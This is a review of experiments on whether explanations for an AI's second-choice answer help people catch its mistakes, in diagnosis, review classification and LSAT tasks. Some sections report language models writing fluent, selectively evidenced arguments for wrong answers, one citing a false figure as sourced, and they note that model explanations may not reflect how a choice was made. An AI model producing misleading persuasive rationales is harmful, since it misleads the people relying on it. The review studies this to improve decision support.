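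Some of the radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong answers might have made the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this kind of coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and displayed a differential diagnosis with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the others, it generated suggestions but did not show them.

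When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 points, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The AI's help made doctors more likely to include the correct disease among up to three diagnoses (74.6% compared with 62.3%). Their first choice was also correct more often (57.0% compared with 47.8%), but that improvement was not statistically significant. The unaided doctors had no reference materials, and the extra questions may have helped as much as the list of diseases. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

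Doctors outside experiments sometimes choose a disease from lower on an AI's list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's differential diagnosis. They chose its top suggestion in 60.9% of visits and a lower one in 23.3%. These figures measure only agreement, so they can't show whether the clinicians were right to choose a lower suggestion.

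### Evidence for two diagnoses

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to a counter-argument. They asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The AI displayed activation maps for opposing diagnoses, highlighting the areas of the image that counted towards each, and made no recommendation.

Participants diagnosed the X-rays first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, on a scale where 1 means every diagnosis is correct, and experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases (P = 0.045). Some of the gain could have come from seeing the X-rays a second time. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps was too demanding. If that pattern holds, evidence for rival diagnoses may be least helpful to doctors like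 those Bussone and colleagues recruited, who had no specialist knowledge. Doctors must also work out why a highlighted area suggests a fracture, which a written argument could explain.

A fluent written argument for the wrong disease may persuade people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI that explained its judgements about skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. Those explanations supported the AI's own answer, but clinicians might also resist a bad counter-argument better than laypeople.

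*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an experiment that comes much closer to what the clinicians in 2015 asked for. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five patients using a program that recommends one diagnosis and explains it. They then diagnose five more using persuasive written arguments for two competing diseases, either from one program or from two programs that each defend a different disease. The researchers measure accuracy, confidence and how far participants feel that the decision is their own. They were still collecting data when they published the paper. All participants see the single recommendations first, so practice could partly explain any improvement with two arguments.

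## How does a system build an argument for an outcome it did not predict?

The case for a second diagnosis could come from the program that made the first one, from another program that disagrees, or from a language model instructed to argue for it. These may look the same to a doctor, but only evidence drawn from the first program can show how that program reached its answer.

### Words that push towards the second choice

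Most classifiers calculate a probability for every outcome and recommend the most probable one. A program can therefore explain a rejected outcome the same way it explains the recommended one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can produce such explanations for any classifier by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

Suppose a classifier labels a book review "positive" and a designer wants the case for "negative". LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the probability the classifier assigns to "negative" for each copy. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a number and estimates the probability for a copy by adding up the numbers of the words still in it. If deleting "dull" usually lowers the probability of "negative" by about 0.2, "dull" gets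 a number near +0.2.

LIME gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. A copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero number, and the words with positive numbers form the counter-argument.

LIME can cover two outcomes in a single run, but when there are more, it repeats the process for each. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a picture of an acoustic guitar, hiding patches of the image instead of deleting words. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The patches for "electric guitar" showed that the fretboard had caused the error. The researchers thought such explanations would increase trust in a classifier even when its top prediction was wrong, because the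 mistake would look reasonable.

Explaining each outcome separately can produce evidence that doesn't distinguish between them. A patch that shows strings might raise the probability of both an acoustic and an electric guitar, so highlighting it as evidence for the acoustic gives no reason to reject the electric. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a stricter method, which looks for the longest highlight that would make the classifier predict the other outcome. For the book review, this would be the largest selection of words that the classifier would label "negative" if given only those words.

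LIME's highlights come from the classifier's behaviour, but they are not perfectly faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. A neural network is harder to approximate by adding up a number for each word, since the effect of "bad" may depend on whether "not" comes before it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, so a second run might highlight different words.

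Bansal and colleagues used LIME to explain RoBERTa, a language-based neural network, because human judges consistently ranked this combination highest of those tested. Judges can tell whether a highlight makes sense to them, but not whether it reflects what the network did. In an earlier pilot with a simpler classifier, highlights that did not seem to match the classifier's behaviour had confused workers.

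### Evidence for and against every outcome

LIME measures how much a word changes a probability, and that probability also depends on how common the outcome was to begin with. *Weight of evidence*, an older idea from statistics, separates the two. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain classifiers. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the definition is:

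weight of evidence = log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ]

If fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it, fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and a weight of zero makes no difference.

The same calculation works for any outcome, whether or not the AI predicted it. Suppose a house is equally likely to have a low, medium or high price, and 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced ones. The alternative to each class is the other two combined, so the alternative to "low" is a group in which 20% of houses are old, the average of 30% and 10%.

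| Price class | Old houses in this class | Old houses in the other two classes | Weight of evidence from "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | log 3 = +1.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | log 0.86 = −0.15 |
| High | 10% | 45% | log 0.22 = −1.50 |

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used weights like these in *Towards the New XAI* to show people the evidence about all three price classes without giving them a prediction.

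The numbers depend on the foil, the alternative that the outcome is compared with. Age counts slightly against a medium price when the alternative is "low or high", but strongly in favour of it when the alternative is only "high" (log 3 again, from 30% and 10%). Alvarez-Melis and colleagues let designers choose any foil. For a long list of diseases, they suggest narrowing the choice in steps, such as explaining first why a virus is more likely than bacteria and then why one viral disease is more likely than the others.

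Strong evidence for an outcome does not make the outcome likely. By Bayes' rule:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

If one patient in 1,000 has a certain tumour, and the symptoms are 20 times as likely with the tumour as without it, the weight is log 20, or +3.0. A patient with these symptoms still has only about a 2% chance of having the tumour. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore also display the odds before the evidence, though some of the ten machine learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with those odds. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting 640 houses from each price class, but diseases are rarely equally common.

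Le and colleagues add up the weights for all of a house's features. They use a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. Among low-priced houses, for instance, it treats old ones as no more likely than new ones to be badly built. Under this assumption, the sum is exact for two classes but only approximate for three or more.

To see why, suppose that the percentages for badly built houses are the same as those for old ones. "Not low" is a mixture of medium-priced and high-priced houses. The old houses in it are mostly medium-priced, and medium-priced houses are more often badly built than high-priced ones. So although the two features are independent within each class, they are connected in the mixture, where 25% of the old houses are badly built, compared with 20% of all houses. The plain sum does not account for this connection.

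| Price class | Plain sum for an old, badly built house | Exact weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.20 | +1.97 |
| Medium | −0.31 | −0.72 |
| High | −3.01 | −3.11 |

The plain sum can even favour the wrong class. Suppose that 80% of low-priced, 15% of medium-priced and 5% of high-priced houses have one feature, and that 10%, 60% and 30% have another. A house with both is more likely to be medium-priced than low-priced, because 0.15 × 0.6 is 0.09 and 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.08. Yet the plain sum is +0.58 for "low" and +0.06 for "medium". Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an exact formula, which calculates each feature's weight given the features already counted, but the weight can then depend on the order in which the program counts the features.

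These weights describe the probabilities in a particular model, so they explain an AI's prediction only if that model made it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that meets this condition by replacing the last stage of an image classifier with a weight-of-evidence calculation. A user picks any of seven diagnoses and sees how much each visual feature counts for or against it. The change had little effect on accuracy, though the test set had only 140 images. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the version with eight features scored 80.6 for one network, compared with 80.3 for the original. For two other networks, it scored between 1 and 1.4 points lower than the originals.

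The evidence in that tool is faithful but can be hard to read. In one version, the features have names, such as "regular pigmentation", but in the other they are labelled "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", and the user has to work out what they are from example images.

### Training a model to disagree

A system can also take its counter-argument from a second model that makes a different prediction. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) consider a model f that advises the user and a second model g. When g(x) differs from f(x) for a case x, an explanation of g's prediction is a *dissenting explanation*. The researchers tested these explanations on people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, and developed ways to produce them for more cases.

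They measure disagreement as the share of cases on which the two models differ:

δ(f, g) = (number of cases where f(x) ≠ g(x)) / (total number of cases)

When there are only two possible answers, one of two models must be wrong whenever they disagree. Two models that are each 88% accurate can therefore disagree on at most 24% of cases, and real models usually disagree less often because they make many of the same mistakes. The two models in the human study were 87% and 79% accurate and disagreed on 10% of reviews, so the other 90% had no dissenting explanation.

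The researchers tried two ways to make g disagree more often. One adds a penalty for agreeing with f:

average of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(g(x), the opposite of f(x))

Here y is the correct answer, ℓ measures how far g's output is from a target, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (A simpler formula printed just before this one in the paper has the wrong sign and would penalise disagreement.) When f is wrong, the opposite of its answer is correct, so both terms push g towards the correct answer, but when f is right, the second term pushes g towards a mistake. At λ = 1, those opposing pushes would be equally strong, which may be why training became unstable at that point.

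The other method, reweighting, never rewards a wrong answer. It makes g pay more attention to the training cases that f got wrong:

average of w × ℓ(g(x), y), where w = 1 + λ if f was wrong and 1 if f was right

| How the researchers trained g | Accuracy of g | Disagreement with f | Share of f's mistakes that g corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method, λ = 0 (no penalty) | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% |
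| Penalty method, λ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% |
| Reweighting, λ = 0 (equal weights) | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% |
| Reweighting, λ = 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% |

The two starting points differ because the researchers used different training settings for each method. The largest penalty reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and the heaviest reweighting reduced it by 3.3, although the researchers describe the methods as creating disagreement without sacrificing accuracy.

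The extra disagreements were also mostly wrong. In the test set of 320 reviews, f made 38 mistakes. Without a penalty, g disagreed with f on about 28 reviews and was right on about 15 of them. With the largest penalty, it disagreed on about 53 and was right on about 14, so the penalty added about 25 explanations that disagreed with f but no extra corrections. Reweighting did better, raising the number of correct disagreements from about 11 out of 28 to 15 out of 48, but most of the added disagreements were still wrong.

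By contrast, disagreement that arises without special training is a useful warning. In the first row of the table, f was wrong on about half of the reviews where g disagreed, compared with 12% of all reviews. A user could reasonably become more cautious just from learning that g disagreed.

Even the largest penalty left more than 80% of reviews without a dissenting explanation, so Reingold and colleagues also looked for ways to reverse the prediction for a single chosen case. For a linear model, they added the case to the training data with the opposite label and retrained the model. A smaller training set gives the added case more influence. With 1,280 training reviews, this method reversed 54% of predictions, and the retrained model was 88.0% accurate. With 320 reviews, the figures were 91% and 84.4%, and with 80 reviews, they were 100% and 67.5%.

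For a neural network, the researchers continued training on the one case until the prediction changed. This took no more than about 20 rounds for 78% of reviews, and the altered networks were still at least 88% accurate on average. But the quickest changes, which took fewer than five rounds, left about 95% of the most influential words the same. A network altered so slightly is hardly independent of the original, and its case for the other label probably uses much the same words LIME would have found by explaining the original network's second choice.

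A designer who can reverse almost any prediction in this way can supply a dissenting explanation whether the AI is right or wrong. The second model's disagreement alone is then no reason to doubt the first, so users have to judge the argument itself.

### Asking a language model to argue for an assigned answer

Bansal and colleagues could find no software in 2021 that wrote reasonable arguments for their law school admission questions. They shortened a textbook's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong options by hand in the same style. A language model can now do both in seconds.

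In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a claim and ten passages from Wikipedia, and told it to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true". They used a separate prompt to ask why the claim was false. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranks fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, wrote that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia as its source.

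Other bad arguments were easier to spot. One was made against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Its errors were to count proposed missions as visits and to treat Neptune's having 14 moons as a contradiction of the claim.

Sometimes ChatGPT did not argue for the side it was given, so both paragraphs reached the same conclusion. Users mentioned this in 26.9% of their explanations of their decisions. The failure was unintended but helpful, because it suggested that the model could not produce a good argument for the other side.

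In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true or a false statement to defend, in three turns of up to 100 words. Because developers train such models to be truthful, the researchers worried that two opposing copies would drift towards a shared position and differ only in wording. To prevent this, they required each copy to keep to a broader position throughout. For example, a copy defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. This keeps the two sides distinct, but it also means that readers can no longer recognise the weak side by its failure to argue.

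The quality of the writing may not help readers either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded which side four language models took on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had them argue both sides. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they argued for the side they had originally taken. Yet when another AI compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. No people judged the arguments, and the AI judge may have been persuaded because it shared the models' opinions rather than because their arguments were better. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question.

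A counter-argument written on request justifies an answer without showing what the AI considered, as did the hand-picked sentences in the book-review experiment. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that the same is true of language models' explanations in general, because a coherent reason for a choice may not be what caused it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that when a program writes an explanation for whatever label it receives, changing the label can change the explanation, whether or not the original was faithful.

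For a doctor who only wants the right diagnosis, an invented symptom would be a more serious problem than an argument the system did not use to make its prediction.

### How a hopeless outcome gets a convincing case

Almost any case contains some facts that fit the wrong answer, so a writer can argue for that answer by leaving out the rest. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) examined how language models do this. They told models to convince an audience that a wrong answer was "definitely correct", and in one prompt also forbade them to admit that any other answer was possible.

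In one example, the question was whether a sentence about two boys throwing pebbles into water followed from a longer description of the same scene. It clearly did, but GPT-4 produced an argument for "neutral", the label for a sentence that the description neither supports nor contradicts. The argument was that the sentence left out the boys' clothes and the dirt path. This gets the facts of the scene right but changes what "neutral" means.

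On 500 common-sense questions, people rated the wrong answers more convincing after reading GPT-4's arguments for them (3.53 out of 5, up from 2.96). They rated the arguments 4.85 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness. With two other models, the increases in how convincing the wrong answers seemed were 0.06 and 0.10. An automated check found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's arguments. The researchers did not run this check on arguments for correct answers, so it does not show whether selective evidence is more common in arguments for wrong ones.

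They also made the task easier by choosing wrong answers they considered only slightly worse than the right ones. They found it almost impossible for people or models to argue logically that a sentence contradicted a description it actually followed from. So some outcomes may be too implausible to defend, at least for the models of that time.

LIME can make a weak case look strong even though it generates no text. If a designer asks for the ten most influential words, LIME can return ten for an outcome with a probability of 1%, just as it can for one with a probability of 40%. The weights for the 1% outcome would be tiny, but plain highlighting looks the same in both cases.

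Showing how strong the evidence is helps with this. In the house example, age has a weight of −1.50 for a high price, so a program cannot present it as a reason to expect one. Le and colleagues describe a seven-step scale, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", for people who find such numbers hard to interpret. A language model's arguments have no comparable measure, though a separate program might be able to supply a rough one. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that even a small outside model could detect systematic differences between explanations given with correct predictions and those given with incorrect ones. It is unclear whether this would work when a model has to argue for an assigned answer.

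Evidence strength is also only as reliable as the model that calculates it. For three equally likely classes, the exact total weight of evidence for a class is the logarithm of the odds the model gives it, plus 0.69. The total is therefore the confidence score in another form. If the AI is confident in a wrong answer, its totals will show strong evidence against the right one.

The weights of individual features can still help in that situation, because users may know that a feature is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who examines an image of a skin lesion and sees that the model treats dense hair as strong evidence. The clinician can set that weight to zero and add up the rest, which may lead to a different diagnosis.

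## Are people more accurate when the AI also explains its second choice?

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with online workers on three tasks, including one with book reviews. People who saw evidence for the AI's first and second choices were no more accurate than people who saw evidence for the first choice alone or no evidence. Some later experiments have found improvements, though few of them made both comparisons.

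### Why the AI was no better than the people

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight of them, including the one on fake reviews, and noticed that the AI would have done better without the person in every one. When the AI is much better than people, anything that makes people agree with it more often tends to make them more accurate, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

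The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Copying the AI then gains people little or nothing, and they can beat it only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the two review tasks, they also paid workers a bonus for scoring above 90%, which anyone who copied the AI would miss. (On the third task, copying the AI was enough to earn the second of three bonuses.)

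In a pilot, three groups of 50 workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw a simple classifier's prediction and confidence score. One group saw nothing else, another also saw highlights on the words that most supported the predicted label, and the third saw those highlights plus words supporting the other label in a different colour. Neither kind of highlighting significantly changed overall accuracy. Highlights for the predicted label made workers slightly more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights for the other label weakened this effect, which helped workers when the classifier was wrong but not when it was right.

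This suggested using the second set only when the classifier was likely to be wrong, which Bansal and colleagues call an *adaptive explanation*. They added the second set when the classifier's confidence was below its median for the task (88.9% for book reviews), so half the reviews in each task came with a counter-argument.

The main experiment added book reviews and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

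| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers to each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy of unaided people in pilots | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Source of the explanations | LIME or a researcher | LIME or a researcher | A textbook and a researcher |

About 100 people used each display, and each person did one task with one display. Everyone except a group with no help saw the AI's prediction and confidence score. Some saw only these, while others also saw an explanation of the top answer, of the top two answers, or, in the adaptive display, of one or two depending on the AI's confidence. On the review tasks, separate groups saw the adaptive display with either LIME or hand-picked explanations, to test whether better evidence would help.

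After the pilot, the researchers predicted that the two-answer display would do worse than explaining one answer, and that explaining one answer would do no better than the confidence score. They were hopeful only about the adaptive display.

### No gain in accuracy

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence score were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they averaged 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. People who also saw an explanation of the predicted label averaged 88%. No kind of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy on any task.

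The table shows P values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two displays were equally good. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer explained, or confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Top two answers explained, or top answer only | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
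| Adaptive explanation, or confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive explanation by a researcher, or by LIME | 0.19 | 0.43 | not tested |

The beer-review experiment found no significant improvement, though it was probably large enough to detect a true improvement of much more than two percentage points. It had 100 people per display, and scores varied little from person to person, with a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points. It could easily have missed an improvement of one point, which might still matter to someone who makes thousands of decisions.

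The finding that counter-arguments did not help is also limited to people who saw a confidence score, because everyone who saw an explanation saw a score too. With the adaptive display, the second set of highlights appeared exactly when that score fell below the threshold, so its appearance added no warning beyond the score itself. The highlights could help only by pointing to a passage that the reader had missed or misjudged.

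### What changed when the AI was wrong

The similar averages combine two opposite effects, as in the pilot. Explaining the predicted answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a small gain on those could cancel a large loss on the other eight.

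On book reviews, explaining the predicted label instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help. Workers may have learned to ignore the AI after seeing a few obvious errors. Among the workers whose written comments the researchers analysed, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

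It is hard to predict what would happen on another task. The AI made only eight mistakes on each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. Different mistakes might have produced a different pattern.

The adaptive display changed how much people relied on the AI, as intended. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw only the case for its prediction. On beer reviews, people using the adaptive display were also more accurate than those using the one-answer display when the AI was wrong, and more accurate than those using the two-answer display when it was right. These differences were smaller on the other tasks and did not produce a significant overall improvement on any of them.

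Workers were less likely to call the explanations useful than to call the AI's help as a whole useful, and they rated explanations of two answers especially poorly. The adaptive version with evidence picked by a researcher was more popular. On beer reviews, 53% found its explanations useful, compared with 38% for the LIME version, but people were about equally accurate with either. On the LSAT, 66% of people who saw two arguments said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A designer who relied on such ratings could easily choose a display that doesn't improve people's decisions.

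The content of the explanations may have mattered so little partly because few people used them to check the AI's reasoning. Only 5% said in their comments that they had done so, and another 9% said they had used the highlights to skim the review faster.

### Doubting the AI and knowing the answer

Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons why the adaptive display didn't improve accuracy. One is that it gives no counter-argument when the AI is confidently wrong, so those errors stay hidden. This can explain little of the result on the review tasks, because only one of the AI's eight mistakes in each set had a confidence above the threshold. Even if everyone had caught that mistake, accuracy would have risen by at most two percentage points.

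Confident errors may be a bigger problem with language models. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, which often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw its probability for every option scored about the same (47.0%) as those who saw only its chosen answer (48.5%). A display that explained the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low would have left out that explanation for many of these mistakes.

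The other reason is that someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. A worker who suspects that a review is not positive must weigh the praise against the complaints, which was the original task. This is harder on LSAT questions, because rejecting one answer leaves three. The AI's second choice may also be wrong, and the two-answer display includes no argument for the remaining options.

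If this reason is correct, evidence for several answers should be more useful when people only have to decide whether to reject the prediction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, gave 60 people a task like this. Participants saw a photograph of a bird, the species an AI had predicted, and five example photographs, and had to accept or reject the prediction. Some saw five examples of the predicted species, while others saw one example of each of the AI's five most probable species. Those who saw only the predicted species were right 54.55% of the time. Those who saw five species were right 64.58% of the time and relied less on wrong predictions.

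Pictures may also suit this purpose better than highlighted words. Many species of tern look so alike that five photographs of the predicted one will seem to match the bird even when the label is wrong. Photographs of several similar species let people look for the differences. But accuracy with the one-species display was 54.55%, barely better than chance, so it was a weak baseline. Some of the improvement may have come from removing a misleading explanation, much as a second explanation returned Hirt and Markman's students to where they would have been with none.

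### Two answers to questions the AI finds hard

More recently, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-answer display only on questions where the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, which is when an adaptive system would use it. The questions covered science problems, logic puzzles, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Online workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own.

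On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%, about the same as people with its help. Most of the improvement came from the 46 questions that the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance.

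Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, since the help worked only when the model was right. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because, judging from the margins of error they report, the difference between the two gains (17.4 and 5.3 points) is not statistically significant. Some difference is also to be expected, because when the model's main answer is wrong, the display contains the right answer only if the alternative is correct.

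Other results do suggest that people relied too much on the AI's suggestions. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61.0% of the time, and only 22.0% of those decisions were correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. On the logic puzzles and the hardest science questions, when most people failed to choose a correct suggestion, it was often the second one. The researchers suspect that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second. Similarly, the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list often gave its first diagnosis even when it was wrong.

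This experiment cannot show whether the second answer helped, because Xu and colleagues compared two explained answers with no help, not with one explained answer or a prediction without an explanation. The first answer alone might have produced the whole gain, or the second might have added to it. Participants could also search the web and use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on them entirely.

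### Would better explanations help?

Cohen and colleagues also compared the LSAT explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment with newer ones by ChatGPT-5. The participants were 80 university students in four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
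|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities for every option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanations from Bansal and colleagues | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanations by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas the one-sided explanations in the earlier experiment helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5's explanations covered more than one answer. The researchers had asked the model for its confidence in each of the four options and a sentence or two on how each related to the question. If students read all four notes, they would have seen some account of the right answer even when the prediction was wrong.

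Cohen and colleagues describe the display as a prediction with a rationale, and do not make clear whether it included the notes on the other options. If students saw only the note on the chosen answer, their success would not show whether counter-arguments help. It would suggest that a good explanation of one answer can be enough, at least for verbal reasoning. In the same researchers' experiment with visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer in only 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the lowest rate of any display.

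Another reason for caution is that each display was shown to only twenty students, a fifth as many as Bansal and colleagues had, and the AI made only four mistakes on the ten questions. No group answered the LSAT questions unaided, so although the students with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the AI's 60%, we don't know how they would have done alone.

Explanations also added nothing to a confidence score when people checked claims about non-disclosure agreements. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether the contract supported each claim, contradicted it or did not discuss it. They had an AI's prediction and confidence, and neither highlighted words nor the training examples that had most influenced the AI improved their decisions. These explanations did not argue for a second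 answer, so the experiment supports only the first row of Bansal and colleagues' comparisons.

The original experiment could also have made counter-arguments look less useful than they are, because workers learned whether they were right after every question and could discover the AI's weaknesses for themselves. One worker on the book-review task reported following the AI's advice for a few rounds, getting two answers wrong, and then reading every review carefully. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out, so a counter-argument could be more useful to them as a warning.

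Workers also saw the prediction before forming an opinion. On the review tasks, the highlights were on the text itself, so it was almost impossible to read the review independently. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people might think more for themselves if they answered before seeing the AI's view. They caution that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

### Choosing the moment by the user's trust

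The AI's confidence in a prediction doesn't show whether the person reading it is too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) used participants' own ratings of their trust in the AI to decide when to show counter-arguments. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople chose between two answers to science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

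Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore showed one group reasons that the AI might be wrong, but only when a user's last trust rating was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. Another group saw such reasons on every question and benefited less. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting users in that group did worse than users who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that when the reasons always appear, people read them less carefully.

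Most of these experiments used a simulated AI that picked the right answer with a set probability and had no reasoning to explain. GPT-4o wrote the reasons separately and was told not to reject the AI's choice completely. A typical response supported bronchitis as the diagnosis but added that something else was possible, which is closer to a warning than to a full counter-argument.

The last experiment is more relevant because the same language model, Llama 3.1, produced both the prediction and the case against it. The model worked through each science question ten times. Its most frequent answer became the prediction, and the share of attempts that reached it became the confidence score. When a user's trust was above 8, the program looked for an attempt that reached the other answer and displayed its reasoning. If all ten attempts agreed, there was nothing to display. This is a simple way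 to avoid inventing a case for a hopeless answer, since the model must have reached that answer itself at least once.

When shown counter-arguments, highly trusting users switched to the model's wrong answers in 42.4% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 56.4% for a group that never saw explanations. Each group had 30 people. The researchers do not report whether highly trusting users also rejected more correct answers. Accuracy at moments of very high or very low trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, but it is unclear how much the counter-arguments contributed, because this figure includes users with low trust, who saw an argument for the prediction instead.

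The arguments may have worked mainly by slowing people down. In another of the experiments, the program made highly trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding, without giving them any reasons, and this also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The highly trusting users in the two groups were also not strictly comparable, because seeing counter-arguments may affect which people still rate their trust above 8 later on.

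Outside an experiment, a program would rarely have a new trust rating after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier questions, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

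## Does a counter-argument work better when it comes from a second source?

When one model gives reasons for two answers, it still recommends only one. If a second model predicts the other answer, users see an argument for that answer and also learn that the two models disagree. Reingold and colleagues tested whether adding the second model makes people less likely to accept wrong predictions.

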